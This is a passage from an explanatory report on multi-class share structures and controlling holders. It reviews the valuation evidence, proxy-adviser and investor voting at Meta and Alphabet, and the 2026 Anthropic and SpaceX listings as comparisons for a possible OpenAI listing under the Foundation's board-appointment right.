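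Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 multi-class listings from 1980–2019 with single-class listings in the same industry and of similar size and profitability, and compared their valuations over time. At the end of the year of listing, the multi-class companies had an average Tobin's q of 3.20, against 2.81 for their matches, a premium of about 14%. The premium lasted through the sixth year and became a discount of about 0.2 in q from the seventh.

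Founders explain much of this pattern. Only multi-class companies with founder-managers younger than 49 traded at a premium when they listed. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between the insiders' votes and their economic stake had widened. On average, insiders' economic stakes fell from 44% to 34% over eight years, but they kept most of their voting power.

Kim and Michaely (2019), who studied 920 companies from 1971 to 2015, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. When mature companies announced that they would merge their share classes into one, their shares gained about 4.4% relative to the market. The same announcement by a young company had no effect. Young companies that introduced a second class gained about 3.5%, while mature ones lost value.

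According to Kim and colleagues, a 2018 analysis by Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, found that multi-class companies without sunsets, where control is perpetual, underperformed. The finding fits the life-cycle pattern, but the sunsets themselves may not have caused the difference, because founders who accept one may already be more confident or more willing to answer to shareholders.

Kim and colleagues' study covers 45 countries from 2001 to 2016. They found no average difference in q between multi-class and single-class companies in the United States, but a multi-class discount of about 4% elsewhere. American multi-class companies did, however, lose value relative to their peers the longer they had been listed.

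They also examined institutional investors' holdings, which are better evidence of those investors' preferences than their answers to a consultation. Institutions held less of multi-class companies than of comparable single-class ones, and multi-class companies with more institutional shareholders had lower valuations. Active managers accounted for most of the valuation effect.

### Whether shareholders earn less afterwards

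If investors correctly price in weak voting rights, the founder bears the cost by selling shares at a lower price, and the buyers earn a normal return. Gompers and colleagues found no reliable difference in returns for multi-class companies. Some studies of other samples suggest higher returns, and others suggest lower ones.

| Return compared with the market | Multi-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
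| Average over three years, listings of 1980–2024 | −6.7% | −22.0% |
| Same, technology companies only | +13.8% | −15.4% |
| Median per year, large listings of 2011–2021 | −22.4 points | −16.0 points |

The first two rows come from Ritter and the third from MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026), which covers American companies that raised at least $1 billion. MSCI also found that 79% of the multi-class companies had at some point fallen more than 70% from their peak, compared with 50% of the single-class ones. However, the groups were small, and four of 30 multi-class companies beat the market compared with six of 30 single-class companies, a difference of two companies.

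The results conflict partly because Ritter reports averages and MSCI reports medians. A few very large gains can raise the average of a group whose typical member does badly. An index fund that buys every company earns a return closer to the average, so it may do well from multi-class listings even if most of them disappoint. Ritter also follows companies for only three years, which ends before the age at which Cremers and colleagues found a discount.

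MSCI's *Putting the spotlight on Spotify* (2018) found that excluding unequal-vote stocks from its indices would have reduced returns by about 0.3 percentage points a year between November 2007 and August 2017. Alphabet, Facebook and Berkshire Hathaway carried far more weight than the other unequal-vote stocks. In North America, most of the extra return came from the performance of individual companies, so it is weak evidence about the effect of unequal votes in general.

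The valuation studies differ for similar reasons. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) studied 1990s listings and found that multi-class companies were valued lower from the first day, whereas Cremers and colleagues found a premium. But the 1990s sample contained many subsidiaries sold off by parent companies and few founder-led technology companies. Companies also choose their own structure, which complicates every comparison, because a founder whose company is in great demand can probably obtain both a high price and extra votes.

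One recent study comes closer to isolating cause and effect. In the 1930s, the Brussels stock exchange marked multi-class companies with asterisks, and in 1934 the Belgian parliament abolished their share structures. As Adams and Ferreira describe, Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found that companies that had switched to unequal votes lost value when the asterisks appeared and gained value when the law changed. Companies that had unequal votes from the start did not react to the asterisks and lost slightly from abolition. The law affected many companies at once, so their prices moved together and the results are less certain than the number of companies would suggest.

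### Whether special votes protect bad managers

Adams and Ferreira used American listings from 2000 to 2025 to test critics' usual expectation that special votes keep poor managers in office. They found no evidence that chief executives last longer at multi-class companies. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) compared 79 multi-class companies with matched single-class ones. Chief executives stayed longer at the multi-class companies, but only because those companies were half as likely to be acquired. The annual chance of a chief executive leaving for another reason was about the same, at 7.0% and 7.6%, and poor performance played a similar part in both groups.

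This weakens the case that control automatically shields managers, but it doesn't show that the boards were independent of the controller, since a founder can also step down voluntarily. The findings are somewhat encouraging for the Foundation's defenders, because a controller that can replace the directors could in principle make it easier to remove a chief executive who performs badly.

### How far this applies to a foundation

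The OpenAI Foundation is unusual by the standards of these samples. Most of the studies measure votes per share, so they could miss a class that only appoints directors. MSCI's 2026 study, for example, divides the controller's economic stake by its voting power and treats anything below 1 as a sign of excess control. If the Foundation had 22% of OpenAI's ordinary shares and 22% of the general vote, it would score 1 and appear to have no excess control, but it would score 0.22 if voting power were measured by votes for directors.

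On that second measure, the gap between the Foundation's stake and its power would be 78 percentage points, compared with an average of about 20 in Gompers and colleagues' sample. That is too large a difference to extrapolate across safely. If investors are worried about the gap, the studies probably understate the discount. The same is probably true if they are worried about the Foundation's small percentage stake, although that stake is worth well over $100 billion, so the Foundation still has a great deal of money at risk.

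The age pattern is harder to apply to OpenAI. A founder's judgment may become less valuable as the company grows and the market changes, but a foundation can appoint new board members, which could delay the discount. The premium at listing may not apply either, since investors seem to have paid it for young founders who both managed and controlled their companies. OpenAI's chief executive is a co-founder, but he doesn't hold the special right.

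Other research suggests that who controls a company matters a great deal. Field and Lowry (2022) found that a corporate parent held the high-vote shares in about 22% of multi-class listings. Within five years, 30% of these companies had merged their share classes and 32% had been acquired, compared with 6% and 15% of similar companies without a parent. Like the Foundation, a corporate parent is an organisation, but it often lists a subsidiary as a step towards selling it. The Foundation's mission depends on keeping control, so it would probably behave more like the founders who rarely give up their votes.

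The biggest gap in the evidence concerns motive. Studies of founders mostly look for private benefits, such as excessive pay or acquisitions made to give the founder a larger company to run. The Foundation might instead delay a profitable product because it considers the product unsafe. Investors would have to estimate how often that would happen and how much it would cost them, and they cannot do so from any sample of founder-controlled companies.

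If investors nevertheless applied a 4% discount, as Kim and colleagues found outside the United States, a $1 trillion OpenAI would be worth $40 billion less. The Foundation, with a 22% stake, would lose about $9 billion, and the other existing holders would lose about $31 billion. Those other holders would have a strong reason to seek changes before the listing. People who bought at the lower price would lose nothing from the discount, but they would gain if the Foundation later gave up its right. Kim and Michaely's results suggest that this gain would grow as the company aged.

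## How investors and proxy advisers vote at controlled companies

Investors who want to change a company after it lists usually start by voting their shares, often after reading a proxy adviser's recommendation. At Meta and Alphabet, outside shareholders have repeatedly voted for equal voting rights by margins of more than four to one, but neither company has changed its share structure. If OpenAI listed, outside shareholders would have no directors to vote against. They could still win votes on other matters, which outside shareholders always lose at Meta, because the OpenAI Foundation owns only about a fifth of the company.

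### What ISS and Glass Lewis recommend

ISS generally recommends voting against directors at companies with unequal voting rights. The recommendation can cover individual directors, a committee or the entire board (Mayer Brown, *ISS Announces 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Guidelines*, 2025). The policy used to apply only to common stock. ISS extended it to preferred stock for meetings from February 2026 (Bell, Ben-Tzur and Gartland, *ISS Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Changes*, 2026). According to Cooley's *ISS Releases 9 Benchmark Policy Updates for the US*, the name of the superior class no longer matters, so a company can't avoid the policy by attaching special rights to preferred shares.

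ISS makes exceptions for certain sunsets, limited partnerships, and high-vote shares too few to matter, according to Baker Botts' *ISS Releases Policy Updates for 2026 Annual Shareholder Meetings*. Akin's *ISS and Glass Lewis Publish 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Policies* (2025) adds some convertible preferred shares and rights of limited duration. To satisfy ISS, a sunset must take effect within seven years of the listing. OpenAI has described the Foundation's right without giving an end date.

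ISS's policy probably covers foundations that appoint boards, though it doesn't single them out. In recent years its guidelines have counted voting rights as unequal if a class of shares can't vote on all the same ballot items or nominees, which would describe OpenAI's public shares. The policy makes an exception for trivial amounts of power, and OpenAI might argue that the exception covers the Foundation's class because it has no general vote. That would be a strange reading, since the class can appoint the board.

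In its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, Glass Lewis generally recommends voting against every director who was on the board at the time of listing if a company went public with voting rights out of line with economic interests. A company can avoid this by setting a sunset of seven years or less on the structure, or by promising a shareholder vote on it at the company's first meeting. Glass Lewis would look at how unaffiliated shareholders voted, so a controlling holder couldn't settle the matter alone.

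The provisions on new listings cover shareholders' ability to remove directors without cause and the voting standard for electing them, but they don't mention a special appointment right either. The Foundation would have all the votes for directors and about 22% of the equity, so Glass Lewis would probably treat the right as a misalignment, even if OpenAI's ordinary shares had one vote each.

Glass Lewis is lenient towards controlled companies in other respects. It doesn't expect them to have an independent chair or a board that is two-thirds independent. But it defines control as owning more than half of the voting shares, whereas the exchanges look at votes for directors. NYSE could therefore treat OpenAI as a controlled company even if Glass Lewis does not.

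Glass Lewis accepts board representation in proportion to ownership for a holder with 20% to 50% of the voting power. A 22% stake would justify about two seats on a ten-member board. If Glass Lewis counted everyone who also sits on the Foundation's board as its representative, OpenAI would be far over that limit. The Foundation could also lose the allowance if its stake were diluted below 20%. Selling new shares equal to 6% of the company would reduce a 22% stake to 20.7%, close to that threshold.

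### What the largest investors do

The biggest asset managers write their own voting policies. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Norges Bank Investment Management all favour one vote per share in principle. In recent years BlackRock has asked multi-class companies to hold periodic shareholder votes on their structures, and Vanguard has supported sunset clauses for new listings. State Street has generally backed proposals to eliminate unequal votes. CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, supports equal votes and wants a time limit on exceptions. These policies mostly concern votes per share, and it's unclear how each investor would apply them to a foundation that appoints directors but has ordinary voting rights on other matters.

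Voting records suggest that the asset managers' support for equal voting rights is real. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025) on Meta put Vanguard's stake at 7.6% of the shares and BlackRock's at 6.6%, or about 357 million shares together. If every high-vote share opposed that year's equal-vote proposal, outside shareholders cast only about 273 million votes against it, so Vanguard and BlackRock can't both have voted all their shares against it.

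Asset managers are much less willing to vote against directors over unequal voting rights than to support proposals for equal rights. At Meta's 2026 meeting, about 85% of outside votes favoured equal voting rights and about 79% favoured re-electing Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company, so at least 64% supported both.

### The proposals at Meta and Alphabet

Both companies have ordinary Class A shares with one vote each and unlisted Class B shares with ten. Alphabet also has non-voting Class C shares. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), Class B makes up 6.9% of Alphabet's shares but carries 58.9% of the votes, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7% of the votes. Investors at both companies have repeatedly proposed phasing in one vote per share over about seven years.

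The table shows recent results. The last column gives the total support each proposal would have received if every outside vote cast had been in favour.

| Meeting | Total support | Estimated outside support | Result | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2025 | 30.6% | 98% | Failed | 31% |
| Alphabet 2026 | 31.1% | 96% | Failed | 32% |
| Meta 2025 | 25.8% | 82% | Failed | 31% |
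| Meta 2026 | 26.4% | 85% | Failed | 31% |

The totals come from the vote counts in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025), Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* and, for Alphabet in 2025, the data site Equibles. The totals have barely changed in several years. The figures in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) work out to 30.7%.

Neither company publishes results by share class, so outside support has to be an estimate. The usual method assumes that every Class B share voted with the board. Meta's 2026 vote shows how this works:

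- Holders of about 342 million Class B shares, nearly all of them Zuckerberg's, cast 3,423 million votes, presumably all against.
- Outside shareholders cast about 1,313 million votes for the proposal and 225 million against, and 8 million abstained. That is 85% support.
- Together, the two groups cast 1,313 million votes for and 3,648 million against, so the proposal received 26.4% of the total.

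Even if every Class A share had been voted for the proposal, it would have received only about 39% of the vote.

The method overstates outside support if some Class B holders didn't vote. If 2% of Alphabet's Class B shares had not been voted in 2026, outside support would have been 92% rather than 96%. If 10% had not been voted, it would have been about 79%, so any plausible correction would still leave a large majority.

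Sponsors' estimates of outside support can be higher than those based on company vote counts. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in an investor network's database, puts outside support at 88% in 2025, compared with about 82% based on Meta's counts. An earlier version of the proposal, also listed by PRI, gave 84% for 2024. The table's 98% figure for Alphabet comes from PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

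Publishing the results by class would settle such differences. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* describes a proposal that Meta do this from 2027. The British pension fund manager Railpen announced its support in advance and argued that disclosure would be a light burden. The proposal won about 65% of the outside votes in 2026 but also failed.

### What controlling votes can override

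Meta's outside shareholders have failed to win small concessions from Zuckerberg as well as large ones such as equal voting rights. In 2025 about 93% of them wanted an advisory vote on executive pay every year, but Meta kept holding one every three years, the option Zuckerberg had voted for. Investors proposed an annual vote again in 2026, and the proposal failed even though the newsletter corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, estimated outside support at 87%.

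Meta's 2025 plan for paying employees in stock passed comfortably, even though about 79% of outside votes opposed it. Glass Lewis had recommended voting against the plan because of its "evergreen" provisions, which automatically add shares to a plan without another vote.

Proposals like these could have a better chance of passing at OpenAI. Suppose its ordinary shares have one vote each, everyone votes, and the Foundation votes its 22% against a proposal asking it to give up its appointment right. If 82% of the other votes support the proposal, the same share as at Meta in 2025, it passes with 64% of the total.

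The outcome would depend heavily on Microsoft, which probably still has about 23%. If Microsoft sided with the Foundation and 82% of the remaining votes went against them, the proposal would get only about 45%. A stock plan as unpopular as Meta's would fail at OpenAI with 38% support if only the Foundation backed it, but would pass with about 57% if Microsoft did too.

Shareholders could not remove the Foundation's right just by passing a proposal, because proposals of this kind are requests that the board can decline, and the Foundation would have appointed the whole board. Shareholders have more power over stock plans, which NYSE and Nasdaq require them to approve. A refusal would hurt a company that pays its staff heavily in shares. OpenAI could largely avoid this risk by adopting a long-lasting evergreen plan before it lists.

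### What a vote against a director achieves

A vote against a director has little direct effect even where outside shareholders vote for the whole board. In 2025, Glass Lewis recommended withholding votes from six of Meta's 15 directors. It opposed Peggy Alford partly because of the share structure. It also faulted Alford, Marc Andreessen, Andrew Houston and Tony Xu for the board's failure to adopt a shareholder proposal. It supported Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder.

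Alford and Andreessen received the smallest shares of the outside votes, about 55% and 56%. All six won re-election. Meta uses a plurality rule, under which an unopposed candidate needs only one vote, so they would have kept their seats even without Zuckerberg's support.

Votes on individual directors are a poor measure of opposition to special rights. In 2026, John Elkann received an estimated 45% of the outside vote and stayed on Meta's board. His low support may have had nothing to do with unequal votes, since he had attended fewer than 75% of board and committee meetings. Andreessen's outside support meanwhile rose to 87%, although Meta's share structure hadn't changed.

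Under Alphabet's stricter rule, a director who doesn't win a majority must offer to resign, and the governance committee considers the offer. John Hennessy, who chairs that committee, received 85% of all votes but only an estimated 54% of those cast by outside shareholders. Because the founders voted for him, he was never at risk of missing a majority.

A separate class that appoints directors changes what outside shareholders can do. At the version of Larkfield where the founder appoints four of seven directors and the ordinary shares elect three, a campaign against an elected director would work roughly as follows:

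1. A proxy adviser recommends a vote against the director, and 60% of the ordinary votes follow the advice.
2. Under a plurality rule the director is elected anyway. Under a majority rule like Alphabet's, the director offers to resign, and a board on which the founder's appointees have a majority decides whether to accept.
3. If investors are still unhappy, they can nominate their own candidates the following year and win all three seats.
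4. The new directors see internal documents, question executives and put their objections on the record, but the founder's appointees can still outvote them by four to three.

That is real influence, particularly if the company wants to avoid a public fight among its directors, but it falls short of control because the founder can use the same majority on any decision that matters enough.

If the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, the campaign can't begin, because public shareholders don't elect any directors. Glass Lewis sometimes recommends voting against other nominees when the directors it blames aren't on the ballot that year, but OpenAI's ballot would have no nominees. Both advisers could condemn the structure in their reports, but shareholders would have no way to vote on their main recommendation.

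Investors could instead protest by voting against executive pay or the auditor, though such votes would reveal little about their views of the Foundation. They could also vote against OpenAI's directors at other companies where those directors stand for election, such as Robin Vince at BNY, which he runs. But punishing a bank's chief executive for accepting an appointment from a charity would be odd, and few investors seem likely to try it.

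### Why some companies gave up unequal votes

Controlling holders sometimes give up their votes, most simply because they are paid to. In 2022 the drinks company Constellation Brands paid $1.5 billion, roughly 3% of its value, to end its family's voting control. The Canadian car-parts maker Magna paid much more relative to its value in 2010. Its founder's trust held less than 1% of the equity but about two-thirds of the votes, and gave up control for stock and cash worth around $860 million. Several large Canadian pension funds objected to the price.

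Other founders have given up their extra votes without asking for anything in return. In 2018 Mark Pincus, who founded the game maker Zynga, converted his high-vote shares into ordinary ones, which cut his voting power from about 70% to about 10%. He kept a large stake, so he stood to gain if the simpler structure raised the share price. Kim and Michaely found an average gain of 4.4% when mature companies merged their share classes, which suggests that he could reasonably hope for a gain.

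In 2016, Facebook, as Meta was then called, asked shareholders to approve a new class of non-voting shares that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell stock without losing control. Outside shareholders couldn't block the plan because Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes. Some of them sued in Delaware, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify. He kept his existing shares, which carry ten votes each.

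These examples are a fairly weak guide to what the Foundation would do. The founders and families were free to give up control for money, but the Foundation holds its right in order to protect a mission. To accept a payment, it would have to decide that the money served the mission better than the power to choose the board. A payment of 3% would be $30 billion at a company worth $1 trillion, and a charity could do a great deal of good with that.

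### What investors can do besides vote

The other ways to press the Foundation don't depend on electing directors:

- **Bargaining before the listing.** Large buyers can ask for a sunset or some elected seats in return for ordering shares. This is probably their best opportunity, because OpenAI can still change its charter without a public vote and wants a successful offering.
- **Price.** Investors can offer less for the shares, which might lead employees and early investors to press the Foundation themselves.
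- **Selling.** Active managers can sell later, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money or pay staff in shares.
- **Litigation.** Shareholders can sue directors who break their legal duties, however those directors got their seats. Meta's directors and Zuckerberg agreed to a $190 million settlement of a privacy case in November 2025. A court won't strike down an appointment right merely because investors dislike it, though.
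- **Public criticism.** Large funds can announce their votes in advance and publish their reasons. This works best when a company can give way cheaply.

Investors asked Alphabet to write AI oversight into the charter of its audit committee. Alphabet opposed the proposal, citing the separate risk and compliance committee it had created in October 2025, and the proposal got less than 4% of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only proposal on the ballot that influenced the company. The timing is consistent with this, but Alphabet may have had its own reasons for creating the committee.

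Shareholders are also less certain to be able to sue than before, because a newly listed company may try to require them to take disputes to private arbitration. Glass Lewis added a policy against such provisions for 2026, under which it may recommend voting against the governance committee of a newly listed company that has one. At OpenAI, there would again be no vote in which shareholders could follow that recommendation.

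### How the pressure changed in 2025 and 2026

Proxy advisers have come under heavy political pressure. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring them to warn clients about advice based on non-financial factors, and ISS and Glass Lewis challenged it in court. That December, President Trump ordered the SEC and other agencies to scrutinize the advisers more closely.

The federal government then acted against ISS more directly. In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it would not take enforcement action against the firm, and raised concerns about concentration in the industry (Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*). The SEC has also subpoenaed records of how ISS's clients voted. ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026) announced a court challenge on September 18.

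Glass Lewis plans to stop giving all its clients one standard recommendation. According to Mondaq, it will offer several perspectives, from one that leans towards management to one that concentrates on governance. Clients who choose different perspectives could then get opposite advice on the same OpenAI proposal. This makes a single headline recommendation against a company less likely, although funds that already dislike special rights would presumably choose a perspective that agrees with them.

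Some asset managers have stopped using proxy advisers. JPMorgan's asset management business said in January 2026 that it would replace them with its own AI system for analysing votes in the United States. As a result, companies will have to persuade more investors separately and will gain less from satisfying ISS and Glass Lewis, though JPMorgan won't necessarily vote more favourably to controlling holders.

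The SEC has made it riskier for the largest asset managers to bargain with their votes. A passive investor with more than 5% of a company can file a short ownership report. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned that an investor could lose this option by making its support for directors depend on changes such as the removal of a takeover defence. BlackRock and Vanguard, which each hold more than 5% of Meta, can still vote as they like, but they risk having to file a longer report if they explicitly threaten to vote against directors to win such changes.

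A company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot used to ask the SEC's staff whether they would object. Cooley's *Glass Lewis Issues 2026 US Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2025) explains that the staff have moved away from giving substantive answers. A company can now decide for itself, and an investor who disagrees may have to sue. Paul, Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* reports that Glass Lewis will no longer oppose governance committee members merely because their company excluded a proposal without the staff's agreement.

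Companies were cautious about using this freedom early in 2026, according to BCLP's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season*, and the equal-vote proposals at Meta and Alphabet both reached the ballot. An older SEC rule could still allow Meta to exclude its proposal in future. Under that rule, a company can exclude a proposal that shareholders have voted on at least three times in five years if it got less than 25% of the vote the last time. The rule counts all votes, including Zuckerberg's, so Meta's proposal exceeded the threshold by less than two percentage points despite 85% support from outside shareholders.

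Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports that submissions fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, while average support for proposals that reached a vote rose from 24.3% to 27.9%. Part of the rise is probably because the number of votes on environmental and social proposals, which tend to be less popular, fell by 47%. Support for directors and executive pay remained strong, so the figures don't suggest a general revolt against boards.

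Individual savers are also gaining more say. Randall reports that more than 900 funds let their investors direct how the fund votes, up from about 400 a year earlier, and that over 400,000 people had enrolled by June 2026. They are a tiny share of fund investors. If enrollment grows, votes on a proposal about the Foundation would depend less on a few large managers and more on what ordinary savers think of OpenAI.

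The advisers' rules may change again before any such vote. ISS's next update applies from February 1, 2027 (Duman, 2026, *ISS 2027 Benchmark Policy Updates and the SEC Voting Data Order*), and a company that lists during 2027 would probably hold its first annual meeting as a public company in 2028.

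## What the SpaceX and Anthropic listings showed

Two companies with entrenched controllers went public in 2026, SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November, and each raised more money than any company had before. Anthropic is the more useful comparison for OpenAI because a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of its board. Anthropic's main control terms were the same on the first day of trading as in September, when it asked existing shareholders to approve them. A company can evidently sell its shares successfully even when someone holds a special right to appoint directors. But Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of the general vote, which protects the company from outside shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation's stake of about a fifth would not give OpenAI the same protection.

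### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Most multi-class companies have two or three kinds of common stock, but Anthropic has five and calls its structure "novel" in its prospectus. The terms below come from the prospectus and from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
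| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
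| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Anthropic's founders could have given themselves shares with ten votes each, as Meta's did. But high-vote shares usually lose their extra votes when the owner transfers them, and each founder, who owns about 240 million Class A shares, has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Each gift would have reduced the founders' control. Class F doesn't depend on how many other shares the founders own. According to Lichtenberg, a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the controlling vote.

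Anthropic's seven founders together own roughly 10% of the company. If they all parted with 98% of their shares, they would own about 0.2% and still control 50.1% of the general vote. Investors seem to worry most about controllers with little money at risk, so this should have been one of the less attractive features of the offering.

The founders can lose the use of Class F in two ways. If most of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes generally split in proportion to the Class A votes, which in effect leaves the decision to the ordinary shareholders. The share also disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for a period of 90 days. This limit is fairly loose, because if three founders remain, any two of them could direct a majority of the general vote.

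Class T has no expiry date, so once Class F ends, the Trust would still elect four directors and the Class A shareholders would decide the other three. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) therefore expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Public shareholders can expect the founders' control to end some day, but not the Trust's.

Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into a Public Benefit Fund. They made up about 5% of the company and were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund's shares have no votes and the Trust's share has no economic value, so Anthropic keeps its charitable money separate from its protective votes. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, has both a large stake and the right to choose the board. Investors might find this combination reassuring, because the Foundation loses money when OpenAI does badly, or they might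 think it makes the Foundation a less independent guardian.

### Who elects the seven directors

Shortly before the listing, investors still had their own seat on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the user loops, describes the arrangement using the company's certificate of incorporation. The listing changed who chooses three of the seven directors.

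| Seats | Who decided them in early October | Who decides them now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The Trust | The Trust |
| 2 | Common stockholders | The founders' company, through the general vote |
| 1 | Holders of voting preferred stock | The founders' company, through the general vote |

The common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, as directors, and the preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The founders can still keep an investor's representative on the board, but they no longer have to.

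Anthropic's public shareholders can vote on these three seats, but they could decide the result only if the founders were deadlocked or had mostly left. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote. Larkfield's outside shareholders, by contrast, could win three seats if they organised a campaign.

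The Trust did not have a board majority in October because one of its four seats was empty. Its three appointees, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, sat with three other directors, and loops notes that the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust could restore its majority by filling the seat, but a special appointment right does not secure a majority while the holder leaves the seats it needs vacant.

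One of the Trust's five trustee seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

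The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such important decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought could preserve Anthropic's mission but also cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The trustees now choose their own successors, so neither the public nor the founders formally elect them.

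Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees can advise, and they can replace the four directors. To halt the release of a model, the Trust would need its directors to agree and win a board vote. Some accounts make the Trust sound more powerful than it is. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls it opaque and able to stop company decisions.

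Anthropic qualifies as a controlled company through either the Trust's seats or the founders' votes, but it may not need the exemption from the rule requiring a majority of independent directors. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan built their careers outside the company, so the Trust's appointees could plausibly form an independent majority once they hold all four seats. The exemption from the nomination rules looks more useful, because the Trust and the founders together choose every director.

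### How founders and employees can overrule the Trust

The founders can't remove the Trust's directors through the general vote, since Class F shares carry no vote on those four seats. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

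If the Trust's four directors decided that Dario Amodei should no longer be chief executive, they could outvote the other three directors and dismiss him. He would stay on the board, because the founders' company controls his seat. The founders could then ask the employees to join them in overruling the Trust, and the dismissal would stand unless the employees agreed. Public shareholders could complain or sell, but neither side would need their votes.

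In November 2023, OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against a nonprofit board when their own shares were at stake. Anthropic's employees also own stock, and they work for the founders. Most of them would probably side with a popular founder in a sudden dispute with the Trust, particularly if the trustees explained themselves badly.

The case for giving employees a vote is that they know more about the company's models than any outside investor, and many joined because of its mission. If the founders wanted to abolish the Trust to release something dangerous, the staff might well refuse to help. The employee vote is a better safeguard against founders who abandon the mission than against founders who make an honest mistake that their staff also make. It gives outside shareholders almost no protection in either case.

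### What changed for the Trust

The Trust gained its power over the board gradually. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created Class T when it closed its Series C funding round, and that the right of Class T to elect directors would grow as the company passed certain dates and fundraising milestones. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents this as the main innovation on an ordinary public benefit corporation. Later private investors bought in even though they could see that the Trust's power was due to increase.

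Just before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave stockholders no way to overrule the Trust. They could convert the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Loops therefore supposed that any means of dismantling the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives some of the voting thresholds for changing the trust. These figures are only a rough guide because the page is compiled automatically and some of its dates are inconsistent. It records one route that required 75% of the voting power until November 2024. After that, the general threshold for stockholders rose to 85%, with a separate 75% threshold for the founders' own voting stock.

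If those figures are roughly right, outside investors could once help overrule the Trust, but only if nearly all of them agreed. Under the structure that Mowshowitz describes, the people who work at Anthropic can overrule it without outside investors. The change made the Trust safer from investors but possibly more exposed to the founders, which matters when judging whether a protective right "survived" a listing. Class T still elects four directors and has no expiry date, but the founders gained a majority of the general vote and a way to bypass the Trust.

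The OpenAI Foundation could face the same kind of change. A listed company might keep the exact wording of the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but issue a new class of stock that gives executives or employees a way to overrule the Foundation. Insiders have their own reasons to want this, so it could happen without investors asking for it.

### SpaceX and a single founder

SpaceX has a simpler form of control than Anthropic, with no body like the Trust between Elon Musk and the board. Musk founded, runs and controls the company, so buyers accepted an arrangement much like Meta's. A company whose founder has more than half the votes for directors is eligible for the same exemptions as Anthropic.

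SpaceX is a weak guide to how investors would treat a company controlled by a nonprofit. Musk has a very large stake, so he gains when other shareholders gain, and buyers could judge him on a long record. A foundation might give up profits on purpose, and no investor has seen the OpenAI Foundation do so at a public company. A successful listing was therefore easier to predict under Musk than under a trust.

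SpaceX's listing may still have helped the companies that followed it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic and OpenAI could benefit from listing after SpaceX, because investors would already have seen how the new index rules worked. SpaceX also showed that the market could absorb a $75 billion offering, which was a record until Anthropic raised $81.3 billion five months later (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

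### What buyers paid

Anthropic planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each but priced them at $83, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The shares have since risen well above that price.

| | Price per share | Compared with offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Planned range | $70 to $78 | 6% to 16% below |
| Offer price, November 18 | $83 | |
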